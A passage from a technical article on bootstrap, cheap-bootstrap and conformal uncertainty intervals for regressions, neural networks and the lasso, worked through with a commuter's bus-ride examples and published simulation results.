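where *S*² is the average squared distance between the refits and the original estimate. The multiplier *t* comes from a t distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are refits. For a 95% interval it is 12.71 with one refit, 4.30 with two, 2.78 with four and 2.23 with ten.

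Suppose a model fitted to all the commuter's rides predicts an average of 30 minutes, and four bootstrap refits predict 29, 31, 28 and 31. The squared distances from 30 are 1, 1, 4 and 1, so *S* is √1.75, or 1.32. The interval is 30 ± 3.7 minutes.

A percentile interval needs enough refits to estimate the shape of the sampling distribution. The cheap bootstrap assumes that this shape is normal, so it needs to estimate only the scale. In large samples, the original estimate's error and each refit's deviation are independent draws from the same normal distribution. Dividing the error by *S* cancels the unknown standard deviation, and the ratio follows a t distribution. The coverage therefore approaches 95% as the data grow, even with a single refit.

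Intervals from fewer refits are wider on average. With one refit, the average interval is more than five times as wide as an interval from unlimited refits, and with two it is almost twice as wide. It is 25% wider with five refits, 11% with ten and 5% with twenty. The width also varies by chance. With five refits, its standard deviation is about a third of its average, so two analysts with the same data could report noticeably different intervals.

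The method needs the same conditions as the ordinary bootstrap, so it does not help with estimators for which the bootstrap fails. Its interval is also symmetric, which suits skewed estimates poorly, such as Efron's correlation of 0.562. Lam shows that the coverage error shrinks like 1/*n* for a two-sided interval but only like 1/√*n* for a one-sided interval, so the two-sided interval can still miss more often on one side than the other.

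The method seems to hold up well in large models. Lam and Liu (2023), in *Bootstrap in High Dimension with Low Computation*, fitted a linear regression with 9,000 coefficients and built intervals for three of them. Coverage was close to 95% with a single resample, which took about four minutes to fit. Percentile intervals reached only about 80% coverage with ten resamples.

Ohlendorff and colleagues combined the cheap bootstrap with subsampling by multiplying *S* by √(*m*/(*n* − *m*)). They tested the result on an estimate of the risk of a medical event, using samples of 250 to 8,000 people and subsamples of 50% to 90% of each sample. With only five subsamples, the 95% intervals covered the true risk 92.9% to 95.8% of the time. Subsample size hardly mattered except in the smallest samples. They recommend at least 25 subsamples. With 25, the interval is about 5% wider than one from large-sample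 theory.

Ohlendorff and colleagues avoid ordinary resamples because the duplicates distort cross-validation inside a refit, just as they distort early stopping. In one simulation, they compared a badly overfitted random forest with a logistic regression of the correct form. Cross-validation on a bootstrap resample gave the forest an AUROC of 64.8% and the correct model 56.9%. On a subsample without duplicates, the correct model scored higher, with 56.1% against 55.1% for the forest. When they used cross-validation to choose between these two kinds of model, the cheap bootstrap with replacement had poor coverage, which got worse as they added refits, probably because the wide intervals from very few refits had been hiding the error. Coverage for the version without replacement stayed reasonably close to 95%.

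Seeds also complicate the formula, because when the original prediction comes from one network, its seed noise is part of every refit's distance from it. In the bus example, the average squared distance would be 8 + 2 + 2 = 12, while the variance of the original prediction is 10. Lam suggests measuring the spread around the average of the refits instead and using one degree of freedom fewer. This requires at least two resamples, and the coverage is exact in large samples if each resample's prediction averages as many seeds as the original. The theorem assumes that this number of seeds is large, so it is only a rough guide for a handful of networks.

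### Cancelling the seed with an auxiliary network

Earlier methods for networks could be extremely expensive. Schupbach, Sheppard and Forrester, in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Neural Network Ensembles using U-Statistics*, trained 50,000 small networks, each on 31 of 1,000 examples, to get intervals for one simulated relation. The method of Huang and colleagues needs as few as four. It removes the seed noise from each prediction before applying the cheap bootstrap, using what they call a procedural-noise-correcting predictor:

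1. Draw random starting weights and train a network on the data as usual.
2. Replace every outcome in the training data with the average output of an untrained network, which is about zero for a common way of drawing the weights.
3. Train a second, auxiliary network on these artificial outcomes, from exactly the same starting weights.
4. Subtract the auxiliary network's prediction from the original network's prediction. (If the artificial outcome is not zero, add it back.)

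The auxiliary network is trained on outcomes that are all zero, but training brings its predictions close to zero only at the training inputs. Elsewhere they still depend on the starting weights and need not be zero.

The correction relies on the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which describes extremely wide networks. In this theory, the weights barely move during training, and the trained network's prediction is a linear function of the outcomes and of the untrained network's outputs. With a single training ride, for example, it might be

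prediction = *s* + 0.9 × (*y* − *s*₁)

where *y* is the recorded duration, *s* is the untrained network's output for the new ride and *s*₁ is its output for the training ride. Suppose *y* is 10, *s* is 3 and *s*₁ is 2. The trained network predicts 3 + 0.9 × 8 = 10.2, the auxiliary network predicts 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2, and the difference is 9. With another seed, *s* might be −1 and *s*₁ might be 1. The two predictions are then 7.1 and −1.9, and the difference is again 9. Under the theory, two networks therefore give exactly the average of an infinitely large deep ensemble.

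The assumptions are demanding. The network must be wide enough for the linear formula to hold. Training must use all the data at every step, so that the order of the data plays no role, and must take tiny steps until it converges. The loss must also penalize moving the weights away from their starting values. In the experiments, each of the two hidden layers had 32 units per training example, or 32,768 units for 1,024 examples. Networks in ordinary use are much narrower relative to their data, and their weights often move a long way, so there is little reason to expect the subtraction to cancel the seed's effect exactly.

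Huang and colleagues build intervals from the corrected predictions in two ways. One is the cheap bootstrap, which trains a pair of networks on the original data and another pair on each resample. The other divides the data into separate parts, trains a pair on each and uses an ordinary t interval for the average. Both need at least four networks, but with only four there is one degree of freedom and the t multiplier is 12.71.

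They tested 95% intervals on a simulated relation, a sum of sine curves with 2 to 16 inputs and 128 to 1,024 training examples. Over 100 new training sets per setting, the intervals from separate parts covered the true value 95% to 99% of the time, and those from the cheap bootstrap 97% to 100%. Dropout, a popular method that switches off random units of a single network, ranged from 86% to 99%. These results seem to come from more than four networks, because the ratio of the widths of the 95% and 90% intervals matches a t distribution with three degrees of freedom for the separate parts and four for the cheap bootstrap, which implies eight and ten networks.

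The 90% cheap bootstrap intervals covered the truth 94% to 99% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. The task was also easy, because the noise was tiny, every interval was for the same point in the middle of the data, and the inputs ran only from 0 to 0.2, where a sine curve is almost a straight line. Huang and colleagues report a few worse results on other data sets.

The correction did improve the predictions. With 8 inputs and 1,024 examples, the squared error was 0.00085 for one network, 0.00038 for a five-network ensemble and 0.00020 for the corrected pair.

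These intervals are meant to cover the prediction that the training procedure would reach with unlimited data. That prediction is close to the true average only if the network is flexible enough and the penalty does not distort the fit, so the intervals do not account for bias.

### From the average outcome to a new outcome

An interval for tomorrow's ride must also allow for noise. The simplest way is to add the variances. If a single network's prediction has a variance of 10 and the noise variance is 25, the total is 35, and a 95% prediction interval is the prediction plus or minus 11.6 minutes. This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, the noise estimate is good and the predictions are unbiased.

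Conformal prediction instead takes the width directly from errors on held-out data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the simplest version, split conformal prediction. For example, the commuter fits a model to some of the rides and computes the sizes of its errors on 99 others, the calibration rides. For a 95% interval, they take the 95th smallest of these errors and put that many minutes on either side of the prediction for the new ride. If all 100 rides come from the same source, the new ride's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds even for a bad model, though its intervals will be wide.

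For an error rate α (here 5%), coverage is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α at any sample size. If no two errors are equal, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration rides. The rides need not be independent, but they must be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable. Rides in a bus diary that spans the start of roadworks are not exchangeable.

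The guarantee is an average over calibration sets and new rides. With 99 independent calibration rides, the coverage over all future rides varies around 95% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. With 999 rides, the standard deviation would be about 0.7 points. Even when the guarantee holds, the interval can cover too few rides at rush hour and too many at noon.

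Split conformal prediction gives up part of the data for calibration. An analyst who already has a bagged ensemble can avoid this with the jackknife+-after-bootstrap, which Kim, Xu and Barber (2020) introduced in *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*:

1. For each training example, average the predictions of only those members that never trained on it, and record the size of the error.
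2. For the new case, compute the same partial average, once for each training example left out.
3. Subtract each example's error from its partial average, and separately add it. This gives a list of lower values and a list of upper values.
4. With *n* training examples and a 90% interval, the upper end is the upper value with rank 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. The lower end is the lower value with the same rank, counting from the largest.

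The interval requires no training beyond the ensemble. Kim and colleagues prove that it contains the new outcome with probability at least 1 − 2α, so a nominal 90% interval is guaranteed only 80% coverage. The probability is over the training data, the new case and the number of ensemble members, which the analyst must draw from a binomial distribution. The guarantee also requires that the examples be exchangeable and that their order not affect the fitting procedure, except through randomness that treats them all alike.

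The doubling of α comes from the method Kim and colleagues adapted, the jackknife+, which refits the model with one example left out at a time. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) notes that the doubling is unavoidable without further assumptions. The plain jackknife, which centres the interval on the model fitted to all the data, has no such coverage guarantee. That model was fitted to one more example than the models that produced the errors, and *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) shows that this mismatch can ruin the coverage for some data and fitting procedures.

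In practice, coverage stayed near 90% when Kim and colleagues tested 90% intervals on crime rates, blog comments and medical spending. They used ridge regression (a penalised linear model), random forests and small neural networks, with only 40 training examples. Their method needed about 55 fits to get about 20 members per left-out example, compared with 800 for rebuilding a 20-member ensemble without each example in turn.

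### Why these intervals do not separate noise from model uncertainty

Held-out errors mix noise with the model's own mistakes, so the width of a conformal interval does not show which is responsible. An interval of plus or minus ten minutes could be that wide because the buses are erratic or because the model is bad.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for continuous inputs, if an interval contains the true average at a new input with at least 95% probability, whatever the source of the data, it must also contain the new outcome at least 95% of the time. An interval for the true average with this assumption-free guarantee therefore has to be about as wide as a prediction interval, however much data there is.

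With continuous inputs, such as departure times recorded to a fraction of a second, no two cases share exactly the same input. The commuter's ride durations might be noisy draws around a smooth curve, or they might contain no noise at all, with a true average that jumps from one instant to the next and equals each recorded duration. The diary fits both explanations equally well, so an interval that is valid under both has to cover the outcomes themselves.

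When inputs repeat, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be told apart, but the interval for the average is still wide if we assume nothing about the shape of the distribution. For the hundred rides at eight o'clock, the earlier interval for the average was 30 ± 1 minutes. If the commuter assumes only that no ride takes more than an hour, the interval that Angelopoulos and colleagues give for this case is about ± 8 minutes. Without any limit on the duration, the interval would have to be infinitely long on average. To get a narrow interval, the commuter has to assume something that the diary cannot fully confirm, such as that durations change smoothly with departure time.

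## Bootstrapping coefficients with a refit on every resample

A straight line is a much stronger assumption than smoothness, but it lets the commuter summarize the relation by its slope, the extra minutes of travel for each minute of delay in leaving. A regression with several predictors (inputs such as departure time and rainfall) has one such slope, called a coefficient, for each predictor. To put an interval around a coefficient, the analyst measures its spread across refits on resampled data, which can be drawn in two standard ways.

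### Two ways to resample a regression

The pairs bootstrap resamples whole cases with replacement, keeping each outcome with its predictors. The analyst refits the model to each resample and records the coefficient.

The residual bootstrap leaves the predictors alone and resamples the errors:

1. Fit the model to the original data, and save the fitted value and the residual of every case.
2. Draw *n* residuals with replacement and add one to each fitted value. Every case now has an artificial outcome.
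3. Refit the model to the artificial outcomes and the original predictors, and record the coefficient.
4. Repeat, and turn the recorded coefficients into an interval, as with the pairs bootstrap.

Suppose three rides at 7:00, 7:10 and 7:20 took 21, 23 and 31 minutes. The best line has fitted values of 20, 25 and 30, so its slope is 5 minutes per ten minutes of later departure, and the residuals are 1, −2 and 1. If the residual bootstrap draws −2, 1 and 1, the artificial durations are 18, 26 and 31, and the slope is 6.5. If the pairs bootstrap draws the second ride twice and the third once, the slope is 8. If it draws the same ride three times, the slope is undefined, because one departure time cannot determine a line. This happens in one resample out of nine with three rides and practically never with twenty, but in models with many predictors, resamples can again fail to determine the coefficients.

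The residual bootstrap assumes the linear model is correct for the average outcome and treats the predictors as fixed, as El Karoui and Purdom (2015) explain in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* The pairs bootstrap does neither, so people often consider it the safer choice.

The residual bootstrap also needs the noise to be equally strong everywhere, because it can move a rush-hour error to a quiet hour. Suppose a third of the rides leave early, a third in the middle and a third late, with a noise variance of 25 for the early and late rides and 1 for the middle ones. Only the early and late rides determine the estimated slope, so its variance depends on their noise variance of 25. The residual bootstrap mixes all the errors and so uses the average variance, 17. Its intervals are about 18% too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval covers the true slope about 89% of the time. If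 the two noise variances were swapped, the intervals would be three times as wide as they should be.

### What the interval guarantees

In large samples, and under certain conditions, about 95% of the 95% intervals made in this way contain the coefficient that the procedure targets.

*Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (Liang and Ma, 2026) summarises the classical conditions for bootstrapping coefficients: the number of predictors stays fixed as the number of cases grows, extreme values are not too common, and no predictor is an exact linear combination of the others. The cases must also be independent draws from one population, and the residual bootstrap needs a correct linear model and noise with constant variance. Each refit must repeat the whole fitting procedure, including any variable selection, because holding the selection fixed removes part of the spread in the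 estimates. The data must also determine a single value for the coefficient, which they cannot do for the weights of a neural network.

The number of predictors *p* may also grow, but for the pairs bootstrap it has to grow a little more slowly than *n*. One result for the residual bootstrap has a stricter condition, that *p*²/*n* approaches zero. With 10,000 cases and 100 predictors, *p*²/*n* is still 1. These conditions describe limits, so an analyst can't use them to determine whether a particular data set is large enough.

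Jiang, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Finite Sample Valid Inference via Calibrated Bootstrap*, point out that the theory behind the bootstrap is mostly large-sample theory. Their alternative adjusts the size of the resamples. Smaller resamples make the refits scatter more, so the algorithm searches for the size at which the scatter matches a confidence region with the right coverage at the actual sample size. The method requires the analyst to specify a complete probability model for the data, which most people use the bootstrap to avoid.

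The coverage guarantee applies to the procedure over repeated samples, and it does not give this particular interval a 95% chance of containing the coefficient. It also does not make the coefficient a causal effect. Suppose leaving a minute later really adds 0.05 minutes to a commuter's ride, and rain adds 6 minutes. The commuter tends to leave later on wet mornings, so the chance of rain rises by one percentage point for each minute of delay. A line fitted without rainfall then has an average slope of 0.05 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.11. With ten thousand rides, the interval narrows around 0.11, more than twice the effect of leaving later. The bootstrap cannot detect the omitted variable, because every resample lacks rainfall too.

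The interval is still a correct answer to another question, namely how much longer the later rides in this diary tend to take.

### The target when the line is wrong

The slope has a meaning even if the true relation is not a line. Liang and Ma define the vector of coefficients for any population as

β = (average of *x* *x*ᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of *x* *y*)

where *x* is the vector of predictors and *y* the outcome. These are the coefficients of the linear model with the smallest average squared error over that population. With one predictor and an intercept, the slope is the covariance of *x* and *y* divided by the variance of *x*.

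This target depends on which cases are in the population. Suppose the average ride takes 40 − *t*²/400 minutes for someone who leaves *t* minutes before or after 8:30. If departures are spread evenly between 7:30 and 8:30, the best line has a slope of 0.15 minutes per minute. For departures between 8:00 and 9:00 the slope is 0, and between 8:30 and 9:30 it is −0.15. Three commuters on the same bus route could therefore report intervals that don't overlap, even if each interval contains the correct slope for that commuter's departure times.

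The pairs bootstrap gives valid intervals for this target in large samples because it doesn't assume the line is correct. The residual bootstrap generally doesn't give valid intervals, because it treats the line's misfit as noise and scatters it over random departure times, whereas the real misfit always falls at the same times. So the pairs bootstrap protects against a wrong interval width when the model is wrong, but the slope between 8:00 and 9:00 still describes the morning poorly.

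### Many predictors

El Karoui and Purdom tested both bootstraps in nearly ideal conditions. The linear model was correct, the noise had the same variance for every case, and the predictors were independent. They used 500 cases and between 5 and 250 predictors, and tested only the interval for one coefficient chosen in advance. For each setting, they simulated 1,000 data sets and drew 1,000 resamples from each.

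The residual bootstrap underestimates uncertainty because it draws from the training residuals, whose variance in any linear model is only about (1 − *p*/*n*) times the noise variance. The variance of the refitted coefficients is too small by the same factor, so the interval is too narrow by the square root of that factor. With *p*/*n* = 0.3, a nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 × √0.7 = 1.64 true standard errors on either side and covers the true coefficient 90% of the time. With *p*/*n* = 0.5, it extends 1.39 standard errors and covers it 83% of the time.

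El Karoui and Purdom summarise their error rates (the share of intervals that miss) as 10–15% at 0.3 and about 20% at 0.5. The exact figures for ordinary least squares are 9.8% and 18.8%. The rest of the range comes from fitting methods that give large errors less weight, whose residuals are distorted in more complicated ways. Liang and Ma repeated the least-squares experiment, and the table compares both sets of simulations with the calculation.

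| Predictors per case | Residual, calculated | Residual, 2015 simulations | Residual, 2026 simulations | Pairs, 2015 simulations | Pairs, 2026 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.3% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| 0.3 | 10.1% | 9.8% | 10.8% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 16.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 0% | 0% |

With 1,000 data sets, an error rate near 17% varies by about 1.2 percentage points by chance, so both simulated values at 0.5 are roughly compatible with 16.6%.

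The pairs bootstrap errs the other way and gives intervals that are too wide. Its error rate at 0.5 is 0%, but intervals that always contain the true coefficient are too wide to detect real effects. Liang and Ma found that it overestimated the variance by a third at 0.3 and by a factor of three at 0.5.

Refits on bootstrap resamples are much less stable than fits to new samples of the same size, because each resample leaves out some of the original cases. With 500 cases and 150 predictors, the original fit has 350 more cases than coefficients. A resample contains only about 316 distinct cases, 166 more than the number of coefficients. When *n* is large and *p*/*n* exceeds about 0.63, a resample almost always has fewer distinct cases than coefficients, so least squares has no unique solution.

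Subsampling without replacement has the same problem, and there the size of the error can be worked out exactly. If the predictors follow bell curves and the noise is equal everywhere, the variance of a coefficient across subsamples of *m* cases, measured around the full fit, is

(*n* − *m*)/(*m* − *p* − 1) × the true variance

The usual correction multiplies the variance by *m*/(*n* − *m*), which works if *p* is small. With 500 cases, 150 predictors and 80% subsamples, this factor is 4 but should be 2.49, so the variance estimate is about 60% too large.

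For least squares, the residual bootstrap is easy to repair. Each case has a leverage *h*, which measures how strongly its own outcome pulls its fitted value, and the leverages add up to *p*. Dividing each residual by √(1 − *h*) before resampling restores the right variance, and this corrected the coverage in El Karoui and Purdom's simulations. The textbook standard error formula also gives the right variance, so the bootstrap is unnecessary for least squares. A similar rescaling did not help with the other fitting methods. For those, it helped to use the error on each case from a model fitted without that case, and to scale these errors to the right overall variance. The error rates then stayed between 2.6% and 5.4%.

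The pairs bootstrap is harder to repair. El Karoui and Purdom blended the usual random weights with constant ones and calculated the blend that gives the right variance. This brought coverage close to 95%, but at *p*/*n* = 0.5, using a blend of 0.95 instead of the correct 0.92 makes the variance about 30% too large. The correct value also depends on the distribution of the predictors, which analysts seldom know. The ordinary pairs bootstrap does even worse if some cases have much larger predictor values than others. In the most uneven data they tried, its intervals were 16% too wide with one predictor per ten cases and 3.6 times too wide with one per two.

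Liang and Ma replace resampling with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data. They train it on the cases with their outcomes and draw entirely new cases from it for each refit, so no case appears twice. With normally distributed predictors, the resulting variance was within about 1.5% of the true value for *p*/*n* from 0.1 to 0.5, and the error rates were between 3.0% and 6.8%. Training a diffusion model only on the residuals did not work, because the residuals are already too small and the model learns their distribution.

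The method did less well on uneven data. In the hardest setting, with one predictor per ten cases, it overestimated the variance by 81%, compared with 32% for the ordinary pairs bootstrap. With one predictor per two cases, it underestimated the variance by 27%, yet its intervals missed the true coefficient only 0.2% of the time. These two results are hard to reconcile. The true coefficient was zero in every simulation, so perhaps the diffusion model learns too weak a relation and centres the intervals nearer to zero than the data justify. If so, the method would do worse in a test with nonzero coefficients.

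### Logistic regression with many predictors

In logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the fitted coefficients are biased when there are many predictors. In *SLOE*, Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues (2021) simulated 4,000 cases with 800 predictors. The coefficients were systematically too large and the predicted probabilities too extreme, because the model reduces its training error by becoming more confident. The problem was hard to detect from accuracy, which was 70% compared with a best possible 77%. More data do not remove the bias if the number of predictors grows in proportion.

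These coverage results are for predicted probabilities, not coefficients. Standard 90% intervals began to lose coverage when there was more than one predictor per 20 cases. Intervals from refitted bootstraps also lacked proper coverage, and were very wide where their coverage came close to 90%. One likely reason is that a resample has fewer distinct cases per predictor than the original data, so each refit exaggerates the coefficients even more than the original fit did.

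Sur and Candès had worked out how much the coefficients are exaggerated, given the number of predictors per case and the strength of the signal. Yadlowsky and colleagues provide a fast way to estimate that strength by approximating the prediction each case would get from a model fitted without it. The analyst divides the coefficients by the resulting factor and also adjusts the standard errors. In the simulations, the corrected intervals reliably achieved 90% coverage, even for predictors coded 0, 1 or 2 like genetic variants, which fall outside the theory.

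In a heart-disease data set with 136 training cases and 20 predictors, the estimated factor was 1.40. Dividing a fitted coefficient of 0.70 by this factor gives 0.50, which raises the odds of disease by 65% instead of doubling them. This ratio of predictors to patients is not unusual in medicine, so the problem probably affects many published intervals.

### The lasso and coefficients that are exactly zero

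When there are more predictors than cases, least squares has no unique solution, so analysts often use the lasso instead. It minimises the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Chatterjee and Lahiri proved in 2010 that the residual bootstrap fails for the lasso if at least one true coefficient is zero (recounted in Das and Lahiri, 2017, *Distributional Consistency of Lasso by Perturbation Bootstrap*). This is a serious limitation because people use the lasso when they expect many coefficients to be zero.

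With a single predictor, the lasso moves the least-squares estimate towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. Suppose this amount is one standard error and the true coefficient is zero. The least-squares estimate then lies within one standard error of zero in 68% of samples, and in those samples the lasso returns exactly zero.

In one sample, however, the least-squares estimate might be 2.5 standard errors, so that the lasso returns 1.5. The residual bootstrap then generates its artificial outcomes from a model whose coefficient is 1.5 standard errors. Only about 30% of its refits are exactly zero, and the rest are mostly positive. In a sample where the lasso returned zero, the bootstrap would correctly have set about 68% of its refits to zero.

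More data do not help, because the standard error, the estimate and the shift caused by the usual penalty all shrink in the same proportion as the sample grows. The bootstrap distribution remains random however large the sample is.

Chatterjee and Lahiri (2011) repaired the residual bootstrap for the lasso by setting every coefficient smaller in magnitude than a cutoff to zero before generating artificial outcomes. The cutoff must shrink as the data grow, but more slowly than the standard error, as *n*^(−1/4) does. With enough data, the estimates of coefficients that are truly zero then fall below the cutoff and the rest stay above it. This makes the residual bootstrap valid when the number of predictors is fixed and the noise has the same variance for every case. *Monte Carlo Simulation for Lasso-Type Problems by Estimator Augmentation* (2014) extends the result to more predictors than cases,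 under further conditions.

Camponovo corrected the pairs bootstrap in 2015. Das and Lahiri's method also handles unequal noise, and it works whether the predictors are fixed or random. After the thresholding step, it multiplies each case's own residual by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, so noisy cases stay noisy in every refit.

### How shrinkage moves an interval off its target

The penalty also distorts intervals for coefficients far from zero. Suppose the true coefficient is 20, the standard error is 1 and the lasso again shifts estimates by 1. If the least-squares estimate is exactly 20, the lasso returns 19. The residual bootstrap starts from 19 and each refit shrinks it again, so the refits centre on 18. The 95% percentile interval runs from 16.0 to just under 20, so it misses the true value even though the least-squares estimate was exactly right. Over repeated samples,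 this interval covers the true coefficient only 48% of the time.

The plain interval, 19 plus or minus 1.96, has 83% coverage. A percentile interval from the pairs bootstrap has about the same coverage. Each refit uses the real outcomes and shrinks the coefficient only once, so the refits centre on 19 and don't reveal the bias.

The residual bootstrap's refits can be used to correct the bias in the original estimate. On average, the refits are 1 below the coefficient that generated them, so the original estimate is presumably also 1 too low. Subtracting the percentiles of the refits' errors from the estimate gives an interval from 18.0 to 22.0, and this version has 95% coverage. The correction is incomplete for ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients and shrinks them in proportion to their size. If the penalty shrinks a coefficient from 20 to 16, the refits shrink it from 16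 to 12.8, and adding back the difference of 3.2 gives only 19.2.

*Higher Order Refinements by Bootstrap in Lasso and other Penalized Regression Methods* (Das, Chatterjee and Lahiri, 2019) shows that a penalty strong enough to select the right variables reliably also makes the bias grow relative to the standard error. An interval from the usual normal approximation is then useless, but the residual bootstrap and the version with random multipliers both reproduce the bias and correct for it.

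Small coefficients remain a problem, and thresholding can make it worse. With 10,000 cases, a standard error of 0.01 and a cutoff of 0.1, the bootstrap treats a true coefficient of 0.05 as zero, even though it is five standard errors from zero. The lasso is unbiased around zero, so the refits show no shift to correct, and they also scatter less because so many of them are exactly zero. By the same arithmetic as before, a 95% interval would cover the true coefficient only 46% of the time. In theory the cutoff eventually drops below 0.05, but with this choice that takes 160,000 cases.

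Das and Lahiri's simulations show something similar. They tested 90% intervals for six coefficients between 1 and 2.25 and four that were zero. In the harder of the two settings they compare, their method's intervals covered the coefficient of 1 only 60% of the time, the coefficient of 2.25 about 80%, and the zero coefficients 80% to 86%. In the easier setting, coverage ranged from 78% to 89%. Their method mostly did better than the residual bootstrap, whose coverage fell as low as 47%, but nearly all of their method's intervals still covered less than 90% of the time. Das and colleagues noted in 2019 that, with the lighter penalty, nobody had found a method whose guarantee holds uniformly, that is, for all coefficient sizes at once.

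Another approach is to remove most of the bias before bootstrapping. The debiased lasso, which Li (2017) builds on in *Debiasing the Debiased Lasso with Bootstrap*, adds a correction to the lasso estimate of coefficient *j*:

corrected estimate = β̂ⱼ + *z*ⱼᵀ(*y* − *X*β̂) / (*z*ⱼᵀ*x*ⱼ)

Here *y* − *X*β̂ are the lasso's residuals, and *z*ⱼ is roughly the part of predictor *j* that the other predictors do not explain. If the residuals are still correlated with *z*ⱼ, the lasso gave the predictor too little weight, and the correction adds back the missing weight. With a single predictor, the corrected estimate equals the least-squares estimate.

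With many predictors, some bias remains because the lasso has shrunk the other coefficients too. Li generates artificial outcomes from the lasso fit, refits the lasso, applies the same correction and subtracts the median error of the resulting estimates. This removes the bias due to large coefficients and can greatly reduce the data required. For the ordinary debiased lasso, the number of cases typically has to be much larger than (*s* log *p*)², where *s* is the number of nonzero coefficients. With the bootstrap, *s* in this formula includes only the small nonzero coefficients. With 1,000 predictors, 20 nonzero coefficients and 3 small ones, the benchmark falls from about 19,000 to about 430, ignoring constants that the theory doesn't specify.

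The quality of the refits is limited by the lasso fit that generates them. *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) requires the lasso's total error over all coefficients to be small on both the original and the artificial data, but analysts can't directly check the error on the original data.

### Clustered cases and near-duplicate predictors

El Karoui and Purdom deliberately left dependent data out of their simulations, but mention them as a known difficulty for the bootstrap. Suppose a study has five scans from each of 100 patients, and the errors of any two scans from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. For a predictor that is the same in all of a patient's scans, such as sex, the true variance of the coefficient is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be with 500 independent scans. A bootstrap that resamples individual scans ignores this correlation,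 and its 95% intervals contain the true coefficient only about 74% of the time. The residual bootstrap also fails, because it draws residuals without regard to patient, which removes the correlation.

The remedy is to draw whole patients, as in the refits of an ensemble. To check whether clustering matters, the analyst can also run the bootstrap by drawing individual scans and compare the intervals. If drawing patients gives a clearly wider interval, the scans are not independent. Residuals that tend to have the same sign within a patient also suggest dependence. For a predictor that changes between a patient's scans, such as a dose, drawing scans can instead make the interval too wide, because the shared error cancels when comparing scans of the same patient.

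Clustering also changes what counts as a large sample. Thirty patient-level predictors are few for 500 scans but many for 100 patients, so the problems at *p*/*n* = 0.3 may return. If the independent units are five hospitals, there are only 126 different resamples, and large-sample guarantees provide little assurance.

Near-duplicate predictors cause the opposite symptom, a very wide interval, and that interval is usually right. Suppose the commuter records each departure time twice, from a phone and from the ticket machine, and puts both in the model. If the two have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of each coefficient is about seven times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. One refit might give coefficients of 3.10 and −2.95, and the next −1.80 and 1.95. Both pairs sum to 0.15 because the data determine the sum, but they contain almost no information about how to divide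 it between the two predictors.

A strong negative correlation between the two coefficients across refits is the sign to look for. Each coefficient has a wide interval that includes zero, so an analyst who looks at them separately might conclude that departure time doesn't matter, but an interval for their sum would show that it does.

The original lasso fit hides this instability because the lasso tends to keep one of the two predictors and drop the other, which makes the choice look much firmer than it is. Which one it keeps can change from resample to resample. For example, the phone's coefficient might be zero in half of the refits and 0.15 in the rest, with the ticket machine's the other way round.

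## Bootstrapping coefficients when the model is not refitted

The switch between the phone's clock and the ticket machine's is visible only if the analyst refits the lasso on every resample. Many analysts skip this because refitting takes too long or because someone else trained the model. Resampling without refitting still produces an interval, but it leaves out part of the variation and covers a narrower target than most readers would assume. The table lists four common shortcuts.

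| Shortcut | What varies | What stays frozen | Target the interval still covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling a stored list of coefficients | Which ensemble members enter the average | The data and every fit | The average of all the fits that the same data could produce |
| Regressing on a frozen model's output | The cases in the regression | The model that produced the output | The coefficient on this particular model's output |
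| Keeping the selected predictors | The cases or their outcomes | The list of predictors, and often the penalty | The coefficients for this list, if the analyst had chosen it in advance |
| Replacing refits with a one-step approximation | The weights on the cases | The original solution, its curvature and the seed | The same target as with refitting, if the fit is smooth and well determined |

### Resampling a stored list of coefficients

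Suppose an analyst fits 100 models to bootstrap resamples and saves one coefficient from each. The 100 values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give an ordinary percentile interval, from about 1 to 3. Some people then mistakenly bootstrap the saved coefficients. They draw 100 of them with replacement, average them, repeat this many times and report the spread of the averages. This gives about 2 ± 0.1, because 1.96 × 0.5/√100 = 0.098.

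The number of cases affects this calculation only through the 0.5, and the analyst can make the interval as narrow as they like by training more members. With 10,000 members it would be ± 0.01, even with only twenty rides in the data set. The interval shows how precisely 100 members estimate the average of infinitely many members, but that average is itself an estimate from twenty rides. If the average has a standard error of 0.5, an interval of ± 0.1 contains the true coefficient about 16% of the time.

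Such an interval is useful for deciding how many members to train. The analyst in this example would need about 400 members to estimate the ensemble average to within 0.05.

### Regressing on a frozen model's output

A transport planner wants to know how much crowding slows buses down. A network estimates the number of passengers from camera images, and the planner regresses trip duration on these estimates for thousands of trips. To get an interval, the planner resamples the trips and refits the regression without retraining the network. Suppose this gives a standard error of 0.10, but training the network on another set of labelled images would typically move the coefficient by 0.20. If the two sources of error are independent, the full standard deviation is √(0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.224, and the planner's 95% interval of ± 0.196 covers the true coefficient only about 62% of the time. With a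 hundred times as many trips, the standard error would shrink to 0.01 while the 0.20 remained, and coverage would fall to about 8%.

Economists call an input that comes from an earlier estimation step a generated regressor. According to Bellemare's *Generated Regressors, or Why Regressing on x̂ Can Be a Problem*, the classic paper on the subject is *Econometric Issues in the Analysis of Regressions with Generated Regressors* (Pagan, 1984). In *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models* (2002, first published in 1985), Murphy and Topel dealt with regressions on quantities that are not directly observed, such as people's expectations. They pointed out that tests based on the usual standard errors are biased even in large samples, and offered a correction.

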